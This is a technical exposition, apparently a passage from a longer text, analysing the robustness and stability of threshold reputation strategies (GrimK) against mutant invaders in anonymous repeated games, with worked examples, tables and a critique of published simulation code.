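| M(K) | 0 | * | 1 | 0 |
| M(K′) | 0 | * | 0 | 1 |

The upper-right entries are zero because incumbents never meet mutants when δ is zero, so the mutants' records have no effect on the incumbents'. Since every entry above the diagonal is zero, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, which is 1 − G′(μ).

A nearby steady state exists for small enough δ whenever the slope of G at the old steady state is not 1. This slope requirement doesn't depend on the mutants' threshold, so an incumbent population that satisfies it meets the first condition against Grim0, Grim1 and mutants with any other threshold.

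The same calculation shows how far the steady state moves. Let m be the share of rare mutants who have good records by the incumbents' standard. For small δ, the incumbents' good-record share changes by about

δ × (m − μ) × G′(μ)/(1 − G′(μ)).

If the slope is below 1, mutants with worse records than the incumbents lower the incumbents' good-record share. If the slope is above 1, the last factor is negative, so these mutants raise it. The middle steady state of Grim2 has a slope of about 1.14, which is why its good-record share rose from 0.918 to 0.940 in the table when defectors arrived. The implicit function theorem guarantees a nearby steady state in both cases, but it doesn't establish that the population would move towards it.

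### Why the proof excludes 1 − 1/e

The theorem concerns long lives and little noise, so Clark and colleagues need to know the slope in that limit. When γ is close to 1 and ε is close to 0, the chance β of living to get another mark is close to 1, and the steady-state condition μ = 1 − βᴷ becomes approximately

(1 − μ) × ln(1/(1 − μ)) = K(1 − γ).

The right-hand side is the number of marks the rule tolerates divided by the average lifespan in periods. If people live 1,000 periods on average and follow Grim350, it is 0.35.

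The left-hand side is zero at μ = 0, rises to a maximum and falls back towards zero as μ approaches 1. Most values below the maximum therefore belong to two steady states, one on each side of the peak:

| K(1 − γ) | Good-record shares that solve the equation |
| --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.39 and 0.83 |
| 0.35 | 0.51 and 0.74 |
| 0.36 | 0.55 and 0.71 |
| 1/e, about 0.368 | 0.632 |
| above 1/e | none |

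The two solutions meet at μ = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. For any larger K(1 − γ), the only steady state left is one in which almost everyone has a good record. (That one exists for the smaller values too, but the approximation doesn't capture it.)

The slope of G gives the same answer. If we differentiate G and use the approximate condition to eliminate K, we find that G′(μ) approaches ln(1/(1 − μ)). The determinant therefore approaches 1 + ln(1 − μ), which is zero only at μ = 1 − 1/e. This is why Clark and colleagues exclude that value from their proof.

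The exclusion doesn't weaken the theorem. The maximum good-record share l/(1 + l) equals 1 − 1/e only if l = e − 1, or about 1.72, and even then the proof applies to equilibria with shares slightly below the maximum. Excluding such coincidences is common in game theory. An equilibrium of an ordinary finite game is called regular if the matrix of derivatives of its defining equations has a non-zero determinant, and Harsanyi proved that almost all such games have only regular equilibria. Van Damme (1981) showed in *Regular equilibrium points of n-person games in normal form* that regular equilibria are also "essential", which means that a slightly different game has an equilibrium close by. The comparison is only approximate, because the steady states of GrimK don't depend on the payoffs, and a slope of exactly 1 instead requires a coincidence between K, γ and ε.

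Being close to the excluded value can still matter in practice. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, Grim37 has steady states with good-record shares of about 0.58 and 0.71, on either side of that value. Grim38, which tolerates one more mark, has neither of these, and its only steady state is one in which almost everyone has a good record.

Lenient mutants can have the same effect as that extra mark. Suppose some players follow Grim1000 in the Grim37 population. Lives last 100 periods on average, so hardly anyone collects 1,000 marks, and these mutants cooperate with practically everybody and have very good records. By the equations above, a population share of about 1.6% is enough to eliminate the steady states at 0.58 and 0.71. Defectors would push these two steady states apart, whereas they pushed the upper two steady states of Grim2 together. Whether lenient mutants or defectors are more dangerous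 depends on whether the curve G is about to separate from the diagonal upwards or downwards. In the Grim37 case, the steady state that remains has more good records, but it isn't an equilibrium at the payoffs used earlier, g = 0.4 and l = 2.8.

As the share approaches its maximum, l/(1 + l), the slope approaches ln(1 + l), which is above the excluded value of 1 whenever l is above 1.72. With l = 2.8, the maximum share is 0.737 and the slope there is about 1.34. In all games with l above 1.72, the robust equilibria that approach the maximum are of the reversed kind, in which the nearby steady state has more good records after defectors arrive. The theorem is correct for these equilibria, but it guarantees less than the word "robust" may suggest, since a population could conceivably move away from a steady state that still exists.

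### How far Grim5 moves

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, Grim5 is far enough from the limit that its own slope is the relevant one. The figures that follow come from a separate calculation using the equations above, and Clark and colleagues do not report them.

Let a share δ of the population always defect. Since 0.9⁵ is about 0.59, 41% of these mutants have fewer than five marks at any time, and the steady-state condition is

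x = (1 − δ)G(x) + 0.41δ.

| Share of defectors | Good-record share of incumbents | How often a good incumbent gets a mark | Meetings between incumbents in which both cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.900 | 19% of periods | 81% |
| 1% | 0.865 | 23% of periods | 75% |
| 5% | 0.778 | 32% of periods | 61% |

One defector in a hundred players thus lowers the share of incumbents with good records by three and a half percentage points. The direct effect is much smaller. If 1% of partners have good records 41% of the time instead of 90%, x falls by about 0.005.

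The rest is feedback, since refusing bad partners gives more incumbents bad records, which leads to more refusals. The slope of G at the old steady state is about 0.87, which means that every reduction in x causes a further reduction 0.87 times as large. The total is

1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.87),

or about eight times the first effect (with the unrounded slope of 0.874). This turns 0.005 into about 0.04, and x falls from 0.900 to 0.860.

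Multiplying the first effect by eight is accurate only for small groups of mutants. At 5% mutants, it gives a good-record share of 0.73, but the actual share is 0.778. The feedback works only through incumbents, who make up 95% of partners in this case, so each further reduction is about 0.95 × 0.87, or 0.83, times the one before, and the total is about six times the first effect.

Other mutants affect the incumbents according to how many of them have good records by the incumbents' standard:

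| Mutants | Share of rare mutants with fewer than five marks | Incumbents' good-record share with 1% mutants | With 5% mutants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always Defect | 41% | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Grim1 | 44% | 0.867 | 0.781 |
| Grim4 | 80% | 0.893 | 0.859 |
| Grim9 | 93% | 0.902 | 0.909 |

Grim1 mutants do almost as much damage as players who always defect, even though they cooperate while their records are clean. Grim4 mutants differ from the incumbents by a single mark, but they still lower the good-record share by four percentage points when they make up 5% of the population. Grim9 mutants raise that share because they refuse fewer partners and so have fewer marks than the incumbents.

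Grim5 also has a uniform tolerance for the first condition, though the definition doesn't require one. Its slope is at most 8/9 at any x, so feedback can multiply a direct change in x by at most nine. Mutants of any kind can change x directly by at most δ, so the total change in x is at most 9δ. The good-record share changes by at most 8/9 as much as x does, so in every steady state after entry, the incumbents' share is within 8δ of its old value. If Alice demands that it stay within 0.01, Bob can name a tolerance of 0.125% before he knows which mutants she has in mind. If he knew the mutants always defect, he could allow about 0.29%, or 3.6% if she demanded only that the share stay within 0.1.

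## Second condition: the incumbent rule stays strictly optimal

The new steady state must be close to the old one, and the incumbents must still want to follow their rule in it. Clark and colleagues cover this second half of their proof in one sentence, noting that players have "uniformly strict incentives" to follow GrimK before the mutants arrive. The reasoning is short, but it depends on a property that threshold rules have and some other strict equilibria lack.

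### A margin for every choice

In a strict equilibrium, a player who takes the wrong action once and then goes back to the rule always loses something. (It is enough to check single departures, because if none of them pays, no longer plan of departures pays either.) In the Grim5 example, with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, g = 0.4 and l = 2.8, the losses follow from what cooperating adds to later payoffs:

| A player's own marks | Loss from cheating a good partner | Loss from cooperating with a bad partner |
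| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.027 | 2.37 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 2.29 | 0.11 |

A player with five or more marks loses 2.8 by cooperating with anybody. A player who departs from the incumbent rule always loses at least 0.027, the amount a newborn loses by cheating a good partner.

Near the surviving steady state, a small share δ of mutants only slightly changes how partners behave, how fast marks accumulate and the value of a good record. If δ is small enough that every loss falls by less than 0.027, all the losses stay positive and Grim5 remains strictly optimal.

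In the contest between Alice and Bob over the definition of robustness, Bob therefore names a tolerance small enough to satisfy both conditions. Even if Alice asks only for a roughly similar steady state, he has to aim for one close enough to preserve the margins.

A margin of 0.027 is small, but one player in a million is too few to overturn it. Tit-for-tat had no such margin over tit-for-two-tats, so one suspicious player in a million was enough to favour the more forgiving rule.

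### What a mutant does to an incumbent's choice

In a population with a single rule, a player can predict exactly what her partner will do from the partner's record. Clark and colleagues note that the record matters to her only for that reason. Once mutants arrive, she can infer from the record only how likely each action is.

Suppose that the mutants always defect and that they make up a share p of the players with a certain good record. An incumbent who cooperates with such a partner gives up g if he is another incumbent and l if he is a mutant. Her expected cost is

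(1 − p)g + pl = g + p(l − g).

A player can't cooperate with incumbents and refuse to cooperate with mutants, because their records look the same. The resulting loss rises faster with p when the gap between g and l is wide. A wide gap makes cooperation easier to sustain, but it also makes each hidden defector more disruptive.

With g = 0.4 and l = 2.8, each percentage point of p adds 0.024 to the cost, which is nearly the newborn's whole margin. Grim5 tolerates more than twice the share of players who always defect that this increase alone would allow (just over 1%), because the defectors also change what a good record is worth.

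### Grim5 with players who always defect

The figures in the rest of this section come from separate calculations, except where the text credits a source. As before, let x be the share of all players with good records and m = G(x) the share of incumbents with good records. An incumbent with a good record now earns on average

y = (1 − δ)m − lδ(1 − γ⁵)

per period. The first term comes from meetings with good incumbents. The second comes from meetings with mutants who haven't yet collected five marks, and who defect while she cooperates.

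Repeating the earlier derivation with these quantities shows what a newborn gains in later payoffs by cooperating today:

(1 − ε)(1 − m)y / (1 − (1 − ε)x).

Without mutants, m, x and y all equal μ, and this is the left-hand side of the newborn's original condition.

Among good partners, those with four marks are the hardest to cooperate with. Defectors collect marks faster than incumbents do, so their share is highest just below the threshold. For a partner with four marks,

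p = δγ⁴(1 − γ) / (δγ⁴(1 − γ) + (1 − δ)β⁴(1 − β)),

where β is again the chance that an incumbent with a good record lives to get another mark. The newborn's comparison then looks like this:

| Share who always defect | Share of defectors among partners with four marks | Newborn's later gain from cooperating | Expected cost of cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.455 | 0.424 |
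| 2.5% | 2.2% | 0.459 | 0.454 |
| 3% | 2.6% | 0.455 | 0.463 |
| 5% | 4.2% | 0.431 | 0.502 |

The loss exceeds the gain once about 2.7% of players always defect. Above that share, a steady state close to the old one still exists, but Grim5 is no longer the best rule to follow in it.

The gain rises at first because incumbents collect marks faster when there are defectors. With 2.5% defectors, a newborn's chance of ever reaching five marks rises from 10% to 18%, so each mark poses a greater risk to her. But a good record is also worth less, since y falls from 0.90 to 0.77, and with more defectors this second effect outweighs the first.

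Newborns are the first to gain from breaking the rule. With 3% defectors, only newborns want to depart from it, and only when they meet someone with four marks. With 5%, newborns would do better to cheat every partner, while players who have a mark still prefer to follow Grim5. Players with four marks are less tempted than before to cooperate with bad partners, because the good record that cooperation would protect has lost value.

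### Forgiving mutants can do more damage

The same calculation for other thresholds gives a surprising order:

| Mutants | Share at which Grim5 stops being strictly optimal | Who first wants to depart from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grim9 | about 1.4% | A player with four marks who meets someone with five |
| Always Defect | about 2.7% | A newborn who meets someone with four |
| Grim1 | about 4.2% | A newborn who meets someone with four |
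| Grim4 | above 5% | |

Grim9 mutants improved the incumbents' records in the previous section, but they are also the quickest to undermine the incumbents' incentive to follow Grim5. This happens at the other end of the range of good records. Suppose Alice has four marks and meets Bob, who has five. If everyone followed Grim5, Bob would certainly defect, and cooperating with him would lower Alice's payoff by 2.8. With 1.4% Grim9 mutants in the population, about 4% of the players with exactly five marks are mutants who would cooperate with her, which reduces her expected loss to about 2.71. Keeping her last good record is now worth slightly more than that, so she cooperates with Bob to protect it instead of punishing him.

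Grim1 mutants do less harm than unconditional defectors because they cooperate with a newborn as long as their own records are clean. They defect on her as soon as she has a mark, which gives her an extra reason to avoid one.

### Why one margin has to cover every record

A record can be any whole number, so a strategy must prescribe an action for infinitely many pairs of records. Strict optimality means that the prescribed action beats any alternative by a positive margin at each pair, but these margins could approach zero across pairs, as invasion barriers can across an infinite list of mutants. Any share of mutants, however small, might then make a different action better at some records.

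The remedy is to require a single positive number that lies below all the margins. *Uniformly strict equilibrium for repeated games with private monitoring and communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2024) makes this a formal requirement for games in which a fixed group of players interact and exchange messages forever. After every history of messages, any departure that changes anything must lower the player's payoff by at least a fixed amount η. Departures that change nothing are exempt, since nobody could lose by them.

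GrimK meets a requirement of this kind because its threshold is finite. It has only K good records, and all the bad ones are alike because their owners always defect and other players always defect against them. So the infinitely many pairs of records give only 2K + 1 different margins, which for Grim5 are the ten in the table and the 2.8. Since there are finitely many margins and each is positive, the smallest is also positive.

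A uniform margin is enough only if the mutants' effect is also uniformly small. The threshold helps ensure this too.

*Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, II* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) gives a rule without a threshold. Players with an even number of marks cooperate with each other, and players with an odd number always defect. A mark therefore brings its owner one round of punishment, and the defections in that round return her to an even number. This rule is a strict equilibrium when g < 1 < l, lives are long and noise is rare.

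With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01, g = 0.5 and l = 2, cooperating at any even record adds about 0.82 to later payoffs. The smallest margin anywhere is 0.32, more than ten times that of Grim5. Yet the rule stops being optimal if any positive share of players always defect. If one player in a thousand does so, about 42% of the players with 200 marks are defectors, because incumbents rarely live long enough to collect that many. Under the rule, a newborn still cooperates with a player who has 200 marks, and so loses about 1.13 in expectation now to gain about 0.81 later. If only one player in a million always defects, cooperating becomes a mistake against partners with about 330 marks or more.

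Few people meet such partners, so the practical damage is slight. But the test requires that following the rule be strictly optimal at every pair of records, and here it is not. This problem can't arise under GrimK, because nobody is supposed to cooperate with a partner who has K marks or more. At each record below K, there are always enough incumbents to keep the share of mutants small.

Even a uniform margin doesn't protect against every kind of small change. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* (Mailath and Olszewski, 2008) summarises earlier results for fixed partners whose observations may come to differ slightly. Strict equilibria survive these differences if behaviour depends only on a limited number of recent periods, but typically don't if it depends on the whole past. Under GrimK, marks are permanent, so its protection against mutants relies on both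 partners reading the same number when they look at a record.

### The margin shrinks near the maximum

Longer lives require a higher threshold K, but the margins don't shrink to zero as K grows, as long as the good-record share μ stays strictly between its limits. When lives are very long and noise is very rare, the newborn's margin approaches μ − g, and the margin of a player one step from a bad record approaches l − μ/(1 − μ). Neither value depends on K. Mailath and Olszewski call an equilibrium "patiently strict" if one margin holds in every situation and for all sufficiently patient players. GrimK equilibria with a given good-record share have a similar property, although the threshold has to rise as lives get longer.

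We can also turn this round and ask how much cooperation a population gives up to secure a margin of η. In the limit, the good-record share has to be at least g + η and at most

(l − η)/(1 + l − η).

With g = 0.4 and l = 2.8, the margin is zero at the highest possible share, 0.737. Requiring a margin of 0.1 lowers the highest possible share only slightly, to 0.730.

In this game, the last small gain in cooperation greatly lowers the share of defectors the population can tolerate. It tolerates about 2.7% of players who always defect when the good-record share is 0.70, but only about 0.6% when that share is 0.73. Both steady states are of the reversed kind, where defectors raise the incumbents' good-record share. As defectors enter, a good record becomes more valuable to a player who is one mark from losing it, until she would rather cooperate with a bad partner than lose it.

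This qualifies the robustness theorem. All the equilibria the theorem covers are robust, but in a game like this, those closer to the maximum share can withstand fewer defectors.

### Being the best rule and beating the mutants

An evolutionarily stable strategy only has to earn more than the mutants do when they are rare. By that standard, Grim5 is much sturdier than the table of tolerated shares suggests. With 5% of players always defecting, the average payoffs per period are:

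- 0.530 for the incumbents,
- 0.424 for the mutants,
- 0.533 for a player who defects in his first period and follows Grim5 from then on.

Nobody in the population uses the last of these rules, so comparing incumbents with mutants can't show that Grim5 has stopped being optimal. Grim5 stops being strictly optimal when defectors make up 2.7% of the population, but the incumbents go on earning more than the defectors until that share reaches about 11%.

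Strict optimality guards against pairs of mutants like those that undermined tit-for-tat, because it compares the incumbent rule with everything an individual could do. It must also hold for each choice separately, which matters because a rule could prescribe a bad action for a rare pair of records and still have a higher average payoff than the mutants.

The ordinary ESS definition is stricter in a different respect, because it covers every possible mutant strategy, whereas steady-state robustness, as Clark and colleagues define it, covers only mutants who follow another threshold. Those mutants face the same choices as the incumbents, so if the incumbent rule is strictly optimal, the mutants also earn less.

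That inference fails if mutants have opportunities that incumbents lack. Suppose mutants can recognise one another by a sign that incumbents can't see. They follow Grim5 with everyone else but always cooperate among themselves, even when their records are bad. If there are few mutants, Grim5 remains strictly optimal for anyone who can't see the sign. But the mutants earn more than the incumbents at any share, however small, because they get 1 from meetings in which incumbents with the same records would get 0. An ESS test that allowed such mutants would detect this problem, which a test of the incumbents' choices would miss.

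Not every ESS is strictly optimal. Fighting half the time in the Hawk-Dove game is an ESS, but each animal would do equally well by fighting more or less often.

### Mutants who don't use a threshold

Clark and colleagues prove their theorem only for mutants with a different threshold, but the argument from strictness applies to a much wider range of mutants. It requires that mutants be rare among the players with each record, not just in the population as a whole. Under GrimK this is true whatever the mutants do.

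Nobody can collect more than one mark per period, so the share of mutants with k or more marks is at most γᵏ. Incumbents with bad records also get one mark per period, so their number shrinks by the same factor γ from each bad record to the next. The ratio of mutants to incumbents therefore stays bounded as records get worse. In the steady state of Grim5, this ratio at any record is at most about 59 times the ratio in the whole population.

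Everything else in an incumbent's calculation is an average over future partners, of whom only a share δ are mutants. So if there are few enough mutants and the mixed population has a steady state, Grim5 remains strictly optimal there whatever record-based rules the mutants use, even if they randomise or are of several kinds at once. The previous section's bound on how far the steady state moves also holds for every kind of mutant, so a single tolerance works for all of them.

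The guarantee covers only very small groups of mutants. The smallest loss from cooperating with a bad partner is 0.11, and a worst-case mutant could eliminate that loss while making up less than 0.1% of the population. Actual mutants would rarely concentrate on the one record where they do the most harm, as the much higher tolerances for Always Defect and Grim1 show.

Heller and Mohlin use a different test for their model, in which players see a few of a partner's past actions. Under "strict perfection", cooperation has to survive a small group of committed players, whatever fixed rules they follow. The other players may adjust their rule to those of the committed players, whereas GrimK has to remain optimal without any change. Heller and Mohlin prove that cooperation passes their test if g < l and players see at least two past actions.

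If players see only one past action, cooperation requires g to be no larger than the chance that a committed player who has defected on someone with a clean sample would do so again. With g = 0.4, cooperation survives if committed players defect on partners with a clean sample half the time, but not if they do so only 30% of the time. In the second case, an observed defection is weaker evidence that the partner will defect again, so the other players don't punish it often enough to deter someone who always defects.

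## What happens over time after the mutants arrive

Steady-state robustness compares the steady state before the mutants arrive with the one after. It holds the mutants' share fixed and doesn't describe how the population moves between the two states. But a group that earns more than the rest may grow, and a population that leaves its steady state may not return to it.

### A simulated invasion

In their simulations, Clark and colleagues let the mutants' share change. They start with the familiar Grim5 population (γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, g = 0.4, l = 2.8), in which 90% of players have good records, and replace 5% of it with Grim1 mutants who all have clean records. Everyone keeps to one rule for life. A tenth of the population dies each period, and newborns join the two groups in proportion to each group's size times its average payoff. If N and M are the shares of incumbents and mutants, and π_N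 and π_M are their average payoffs, the mutants' share of the newborns is

Mπ_M / (Nπ_N + Mπ_M).

The mutants do well at first because they defect on incumbents who still consider their records good. As more newborns become mutants, the share of the population that follows Grim5 and has a good record falls. But the mutants collect marks quickly, so the incumbents stop cooperating with them and their payoffs drop below the incumbents'. The mutants eventually die out, and the share of the population that follows Grim5 and has a good record returns to 90%.

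The published code has a slip in the payoffs. When a Grim1 player with a clean record meets an incumbent with one to four marks, the code pays both players 1, as if both had cooperated. But Grim1 requires the mutant to defect, and the part of the code that updates records does treat him as defecting. He should earn 1.4 and the incumbent should lose 2.8. A separate run with these payoffs gives the following:

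| Periods since the mutants arrived | Mutants' share | Incumbents' average payoff | Mutants' average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0% | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 5.6% | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 0.61 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 6.9% | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 7.1% | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 7.2% | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 7.0% | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The payoff error in the published code doesn't change the pattern. The mutants peak at about 6.4% of the population after six periods with the published code, and at 7.2% after eight periods with the corrected payoffs.

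The sudden drop after period 4 comes from how the simulation begins. All the mutants arrive at the same moment with clean records, so none of them can have five marks until period 5, and until then incumbents with good records cooperate with all of them. In period 5, the mutants who got a mark every time lose their good records together. Mutants who arrived with the mix of records found in a settled group of Grim1 players would not have had this head start.

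Players in the simulation also can't abandon a rule that is no longer their best choice. This matters because Grim5 stops being strictly optimal in the steady state at a Grim1 share of about 4.2%, which is below the 5% used here. The simulation shows that Grim5 can outcompete Grim1 from 5%, but a newborn who could choose freely might do better with a third rule.

Clark and colleagues found similar results with Grim9 mutants, except that these mutants' average payoff never exceeded the incumbents', even at the start. The code gives the Grim9 mutants a payoff of 1 in meetings where they should lose 2.8, so correcting it would strengthen this result. Clark and colleagues also simulated a Grim8 population (γ = 0.95, ε = 0.05, g = 0.5, l = 4) with a good-record share of 0.613. The incumbents again recovered, whether the mutants were Grim3 or Grim13.

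### What a rare mutant earns over a lifetime

A mutant's early success is a poor predictor of whether his group will last. Newborns join the two groups in proportion to payoffs, so the group's survival depends on how much a mutant earns over his whole life. Clark and colleagues don't report this lifetime payoff, but it is easy to calculate when mutants are too rare to affect the incumbents' records.

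In his first period, a newborn Grim1 player in the Grim5 population meets a clean partner with probability 0.37 and earns 1. With probability 0.53 he meets someone with one to four marks and earns 1.4 by defecting. The remaining partners have bad records and give him nothing. His expected payoff is 0.37 + 0.53 × 1.4, or about 1.11, compared with 0.90 for a newborn incumbent.

If he survives to the next period, he has a two-in-three chance of having a mark by then. From then on he defects on everyone, earning 1.26 per period until he has five marks and nothing after that. Over a life that lasts ten periods on average, he can expect to earn about 5.3, while an incumbent can expect 8.1.

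Dividing these totals by ten gives the averages per period:

| Rule | Average payoff per period over a lifetime | Ratio to the incumbents' payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grim5 (incumbents) | 0.81 | 1 |
| Grim4 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Grim9 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Grim1 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Always Defect | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Under the simulation's birth rule, the last column is the number of newborns one player can expect to add to his own group over his lifetime. A rare group of Grim1 players replaces every hundred of its members with about 65, so it shrinks from one generation to the next, however well its members do when young. A rare group of Grim4 players shrinks much more slowly.

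Grim9 players fail for the opposite reason. While they have fewer than five marks, they earn almost as much as incumbents, about 0.80 per period, and lose only when they cooperate with incumbents who have five to eight marks. Only about 7% of them live to collect five marks. Those who do still consider their own records good and keep cooperating with partners who don't cooperate with them, at a loss of about 2.6 per period.

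The same mistake is worse in the Grim8 population, where an incumbent earns 0.38 per period on average, a rare Grim3 player earns 0.32, and a rare Grim13 player loses 0.27.

These results are examples of a general rule. In a steady state, a newborn incumbent can expect to earn the population's average payoff. If the equilibrium is strict, any rule that leads to different behaviour gives a newborn less than that. So any rare mutant who sees only records and behaves differently fails to replace himself. This also holds for rules without a threshold, but it assumes that the incumbents' records stay where they are.

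The rule also protects a population of defectors, because Always Defect is a strict equilibrium and an evolutionarily stable strategy in the model, as Clark and colleagues point out. They acknowledge that they haven't analysed how a population could move from Always Defect to GrimK. They suggest random mutation as a possible route but don't develop the argument.

It looks hard for mutation to move a population from unconditional defection to Grim5. With the payoffs of the Grim5 example, 41% of unconditional defectors are young enough to have fewer than five marks. A rare Grim5 player cooperates with all of them while his own record is good, and loses 0.64 per period on average over his life. In the steady state, defectors do better than Grim5 players until Grim5 players make up nearly nine tenths of the population. Mutation would have to bring in a very large group of Grim5 players at once,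 or the population would have to move to some other rule first.

### Good records lead to more good records

When the mutants die out, the incumbents have more marks than they had before the mutants arrived. The population recovers only if its records return to the old steady state. Clark and colleagues prove a theorem about this return for populations in which everyone follows the same GrimK rule.

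Call one distribution of records better than another if, for every number of marks k below K, at least as many players have k marks or fewer. Let x_k be the share of players with k marks or fewer, so that the good-record share μ is x_{K−1}. In the next period this share is

x_k′ = 1 − γ + γ(1 − (1 − ε)μ)x_{k−1} + γ(1 − ε)μx_k.

The first part is the newborns, the second is the survivors who had at most k − 1 marks and got another, and the third is the survivors who had at most k marks and avoided a new one. For k = 0, the term with x_{k−1} is absent.

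The right-hand side never falls when x_{k−1}, x_k or μ rises. This holds for μ because a player who meets more good partners gets fewer marks. So if one distribution is better than another in one period, it is at least as good in every later period. Better records make players more cooperative and also make others more cooperative towards them.

The theorem follows from this. Suppose everyone starts with a clean record. No distribution is better, so the next period's distribution can't be. Since the order is preserved, every later distribution is also no better than the one before it. The shares therefore fall towards a limit, which must be a steady state. Order preservation also keeps them from falling below the best steady state, because the population started above it, so the limit is the best steady state. Any other population that starts with better records than the best steady state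 stays between that steady state and the path from all-clean records, so it converges to the best steady state too. Similarly, any population that starts below the worst steady state converges to the worst one.

Clark and colleagues illustrate the theorem with Grim1, using γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02. The only steady state then has a good-record share of 0.248. If everyone starts with a good record, the share falls to 0.79 after five periods and 0.30 after ten. If everyone starts with a bad record, newborns raise the share to 0.20 after one period and 0.24 after three.

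When there is only one steady state, it is both the best and the worst, and the population converges to it from every starting point. Grim5 has only one in the simulated example, so its share of good records must return to 0.900 once the mutants are gone, however much damage the mutants did.

Clark and colleagues count this as an advantage of GrimK. More complicated strategies sometimes sustain cooperation where GrimK can't, but under those strategies, better records today don't always lead to better records tomorrow.

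### A steady state that the population leaves

Grim2 with the same γ and ε has three steady states, with good-record shares of 0.647, 0.918 and 0.986. According to the theorem, a population that starts above 0.986 settles there, and one that starts below 0.647 settles there. Clark and colleagues remark in their 2021 article that several steady states for one rule correspond to different starting points in the infinitely distant past. The theorem doesn't cover populations that start between 0.647 and 0.986, or the steady state at 0.918.

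But the property behind the theorem also covers this case. G(x) is the share of players with good records that results if incumbents with good records cooperate in a share x of their matches. If the population starts with the records that result from x = 0.93, then G(0.93), or about 93.2%, of players have good records, so a good player cooperates in more than 93% of her matches. The next period's records are therefore better, and because the order is preserved, they keep improving until the share of players with good records reaches 98.6%.

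If the population starts with the records that would result from x = 0.91, only 90.9% of players have good records, which is slightly too few to maintain that distribution. Records get worse each period, and the population ends up at 0.647.

A small change in records dies out if the slope of G at the steady state is below 1 and grows if the slope is above 1. The slopes at the three steady states of Grim2 are about 0.77, 1.14 and 0.73, so only the middle one is unstable. Because G always starts above the diagonal, stable and unstable steady states alternate, and the least cooperative one is stable (leaving aside cases where the curve only touches the diagonal).

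With g = 0.3 and l = 4, Grim2 is a strict equilibrium in all three steady states. All three also satisfy the definition of steady-state robustness against mutants with another threshold, since the slope isn't exactly 1 at any of them. So a population can be in a formally robust equilibrium and still move away from it after the slightest disturbance.

Mutants can cause the disturbance. If 0.4% of players always defect, the middle steady state moves up from 0.918 to 0.940. This is the nearby steady state that the definition requires, but the population doesn't move to it. Suppose the defectors already have their usual mix of records, which is worse than the incumbents' mix. Good incumbents then meet slightly more bad partners than before, so the incumbents' records deteriorate and the population falls to the lowest steady state, at 0.643.

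The population moves away from the middle steady state slowly. Near that state, a small deviation grows by only 2.6% per period and takes about 27 periods to double, while players live five periods on average. With 0.4% defectors, the good-record share takes roughly a hundred periods to fall below 0.70. An observer watching for only a few generations might well think the population was stable.

The defectors don't have to survive for this to happen. Under the simulation's birth rule they would soon die out, because a rare defector earns only 0.43 per period over his life while an incumbent earns 0.84. But they would leave the incumbents slightly below 0.918, and the incumbents' own refusals would then complete the process.

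The Grim8 simulation avoided this problem because Clark and colleagues started it from a stable steady state, where the share of good records is about 0.613. With the same parameters, Grim8 also has steady states at about 0.825 and 0.996, but it is a strict equilibrium only at 0.613 and 0.825. If they had started from 0.825, where 68% of meetings are cooperative instead of 38%, the slope would have been about 1.20, and even a failed invasion could have permanently moved the population away from that steady state.

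### Stability in the limit of long lives and little noise

The proof of the robustness theorem requires only that the good-record share μ not be exactly 1 − 1/e (about 0.632), where the slope of G is 1 in the limit. Stability depends on whether μ is above or below that value, and every steady state above it that could be a cooperative equilibrium is unstable.

When l is above about 1.72, the maximum share l/(1 + l) is above the threshold share. In all such games, the equilibria near the maximum pass the robustness test, but a small disturbance can still drive the population away from them. Clark and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but the slope in their proof and their result that better records stay better together imply it.

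The convergence theorem doesn't contradict this. For the thresholds in question, there are three steady states, and the equilibrium near the maximum is the middle one. GrimK is not an equilibrium in the best steady state, where almost everyone has a good record.

When l = 2.5, the maximum share of good records is 0.714, which makes about 51% of meetings cooperative. The same threshold K also has a steady state at about 0.54, where only 29% of meetings are cooperative. The share falls from 0.714 to 0.54 if a disturbance makes records slightly worse, but climbs towards 1 if it makes them slightly better, and GrimK stops being the best rule during that climb.

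We can also work out how quickly this happens. In the limit, a player's record turns bad after she has met K bad partners, so the share of bad records today depends on how many bad partners players met over a long stretch of the past. If a small deviation grows at rate r per average lifetime, r has to satisfy

r = 1 − (1 − μ)^r.

A positive solution exists only if μ is above 1 − 1/e. At μ = 0.714 the solution is about 0.37, so a deviation grows by about 45% per average lifetime and doubles in less than two lifetimes. If people live a thousand periods, the deviation barely changes from one period to the next, even though it grows quickly over generations.

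If we require stability as well as robustness, the maximum good-record share in the limit is therefore the smaller of l/(1 + l) and 0.632, rather than l/(1 + l). Threshold rules can then make at most about 40% of meetings cooperative, however large l is. If g is above 0.632, they can't sustain any cooperation in a stable steady state, because μ has to be above g. For example, with g = 0.7 and l = 4, the cooperative equilibria in the limit have good-record shares between 0.7 and 0.8, and all of them are unstable.

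This seriously restricts the theorem, but only in the limit. Grim5 in the main example has a good-record share of 0.900 and a slope of 0.87, so it is stable. With shorter lives and more noise, a population can cooperate at a high level and also return to its steady state.

### How ecologists study invasions

Ecologists also ask whether a new type of animal or plant can spread among residents. Their basic measure is **invasion fitness**, the long-run growth rate of a mutant group that is still too rare to affect the residents. The mutants can spread if it is positive and disappear if it is negative. The lifetime ratios for Grim1, Grim9 and the others also show whether mutants can spread. A ratio below 1 means that each generation of mutants is smaller than the last, so invasion fitness is negative.

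Invasion analysis assumes that the residents have settled before the mutants arrive, usually because mutations are rare enough to give the population time to settle between them. A real population would not stay at an unstable steady state, such as the middle one of Grim2, because any small disturbance would move it away. An ecologist would therefore rule out this equilibrium before considering mutants, but the definition of steady-state robustness allows it.

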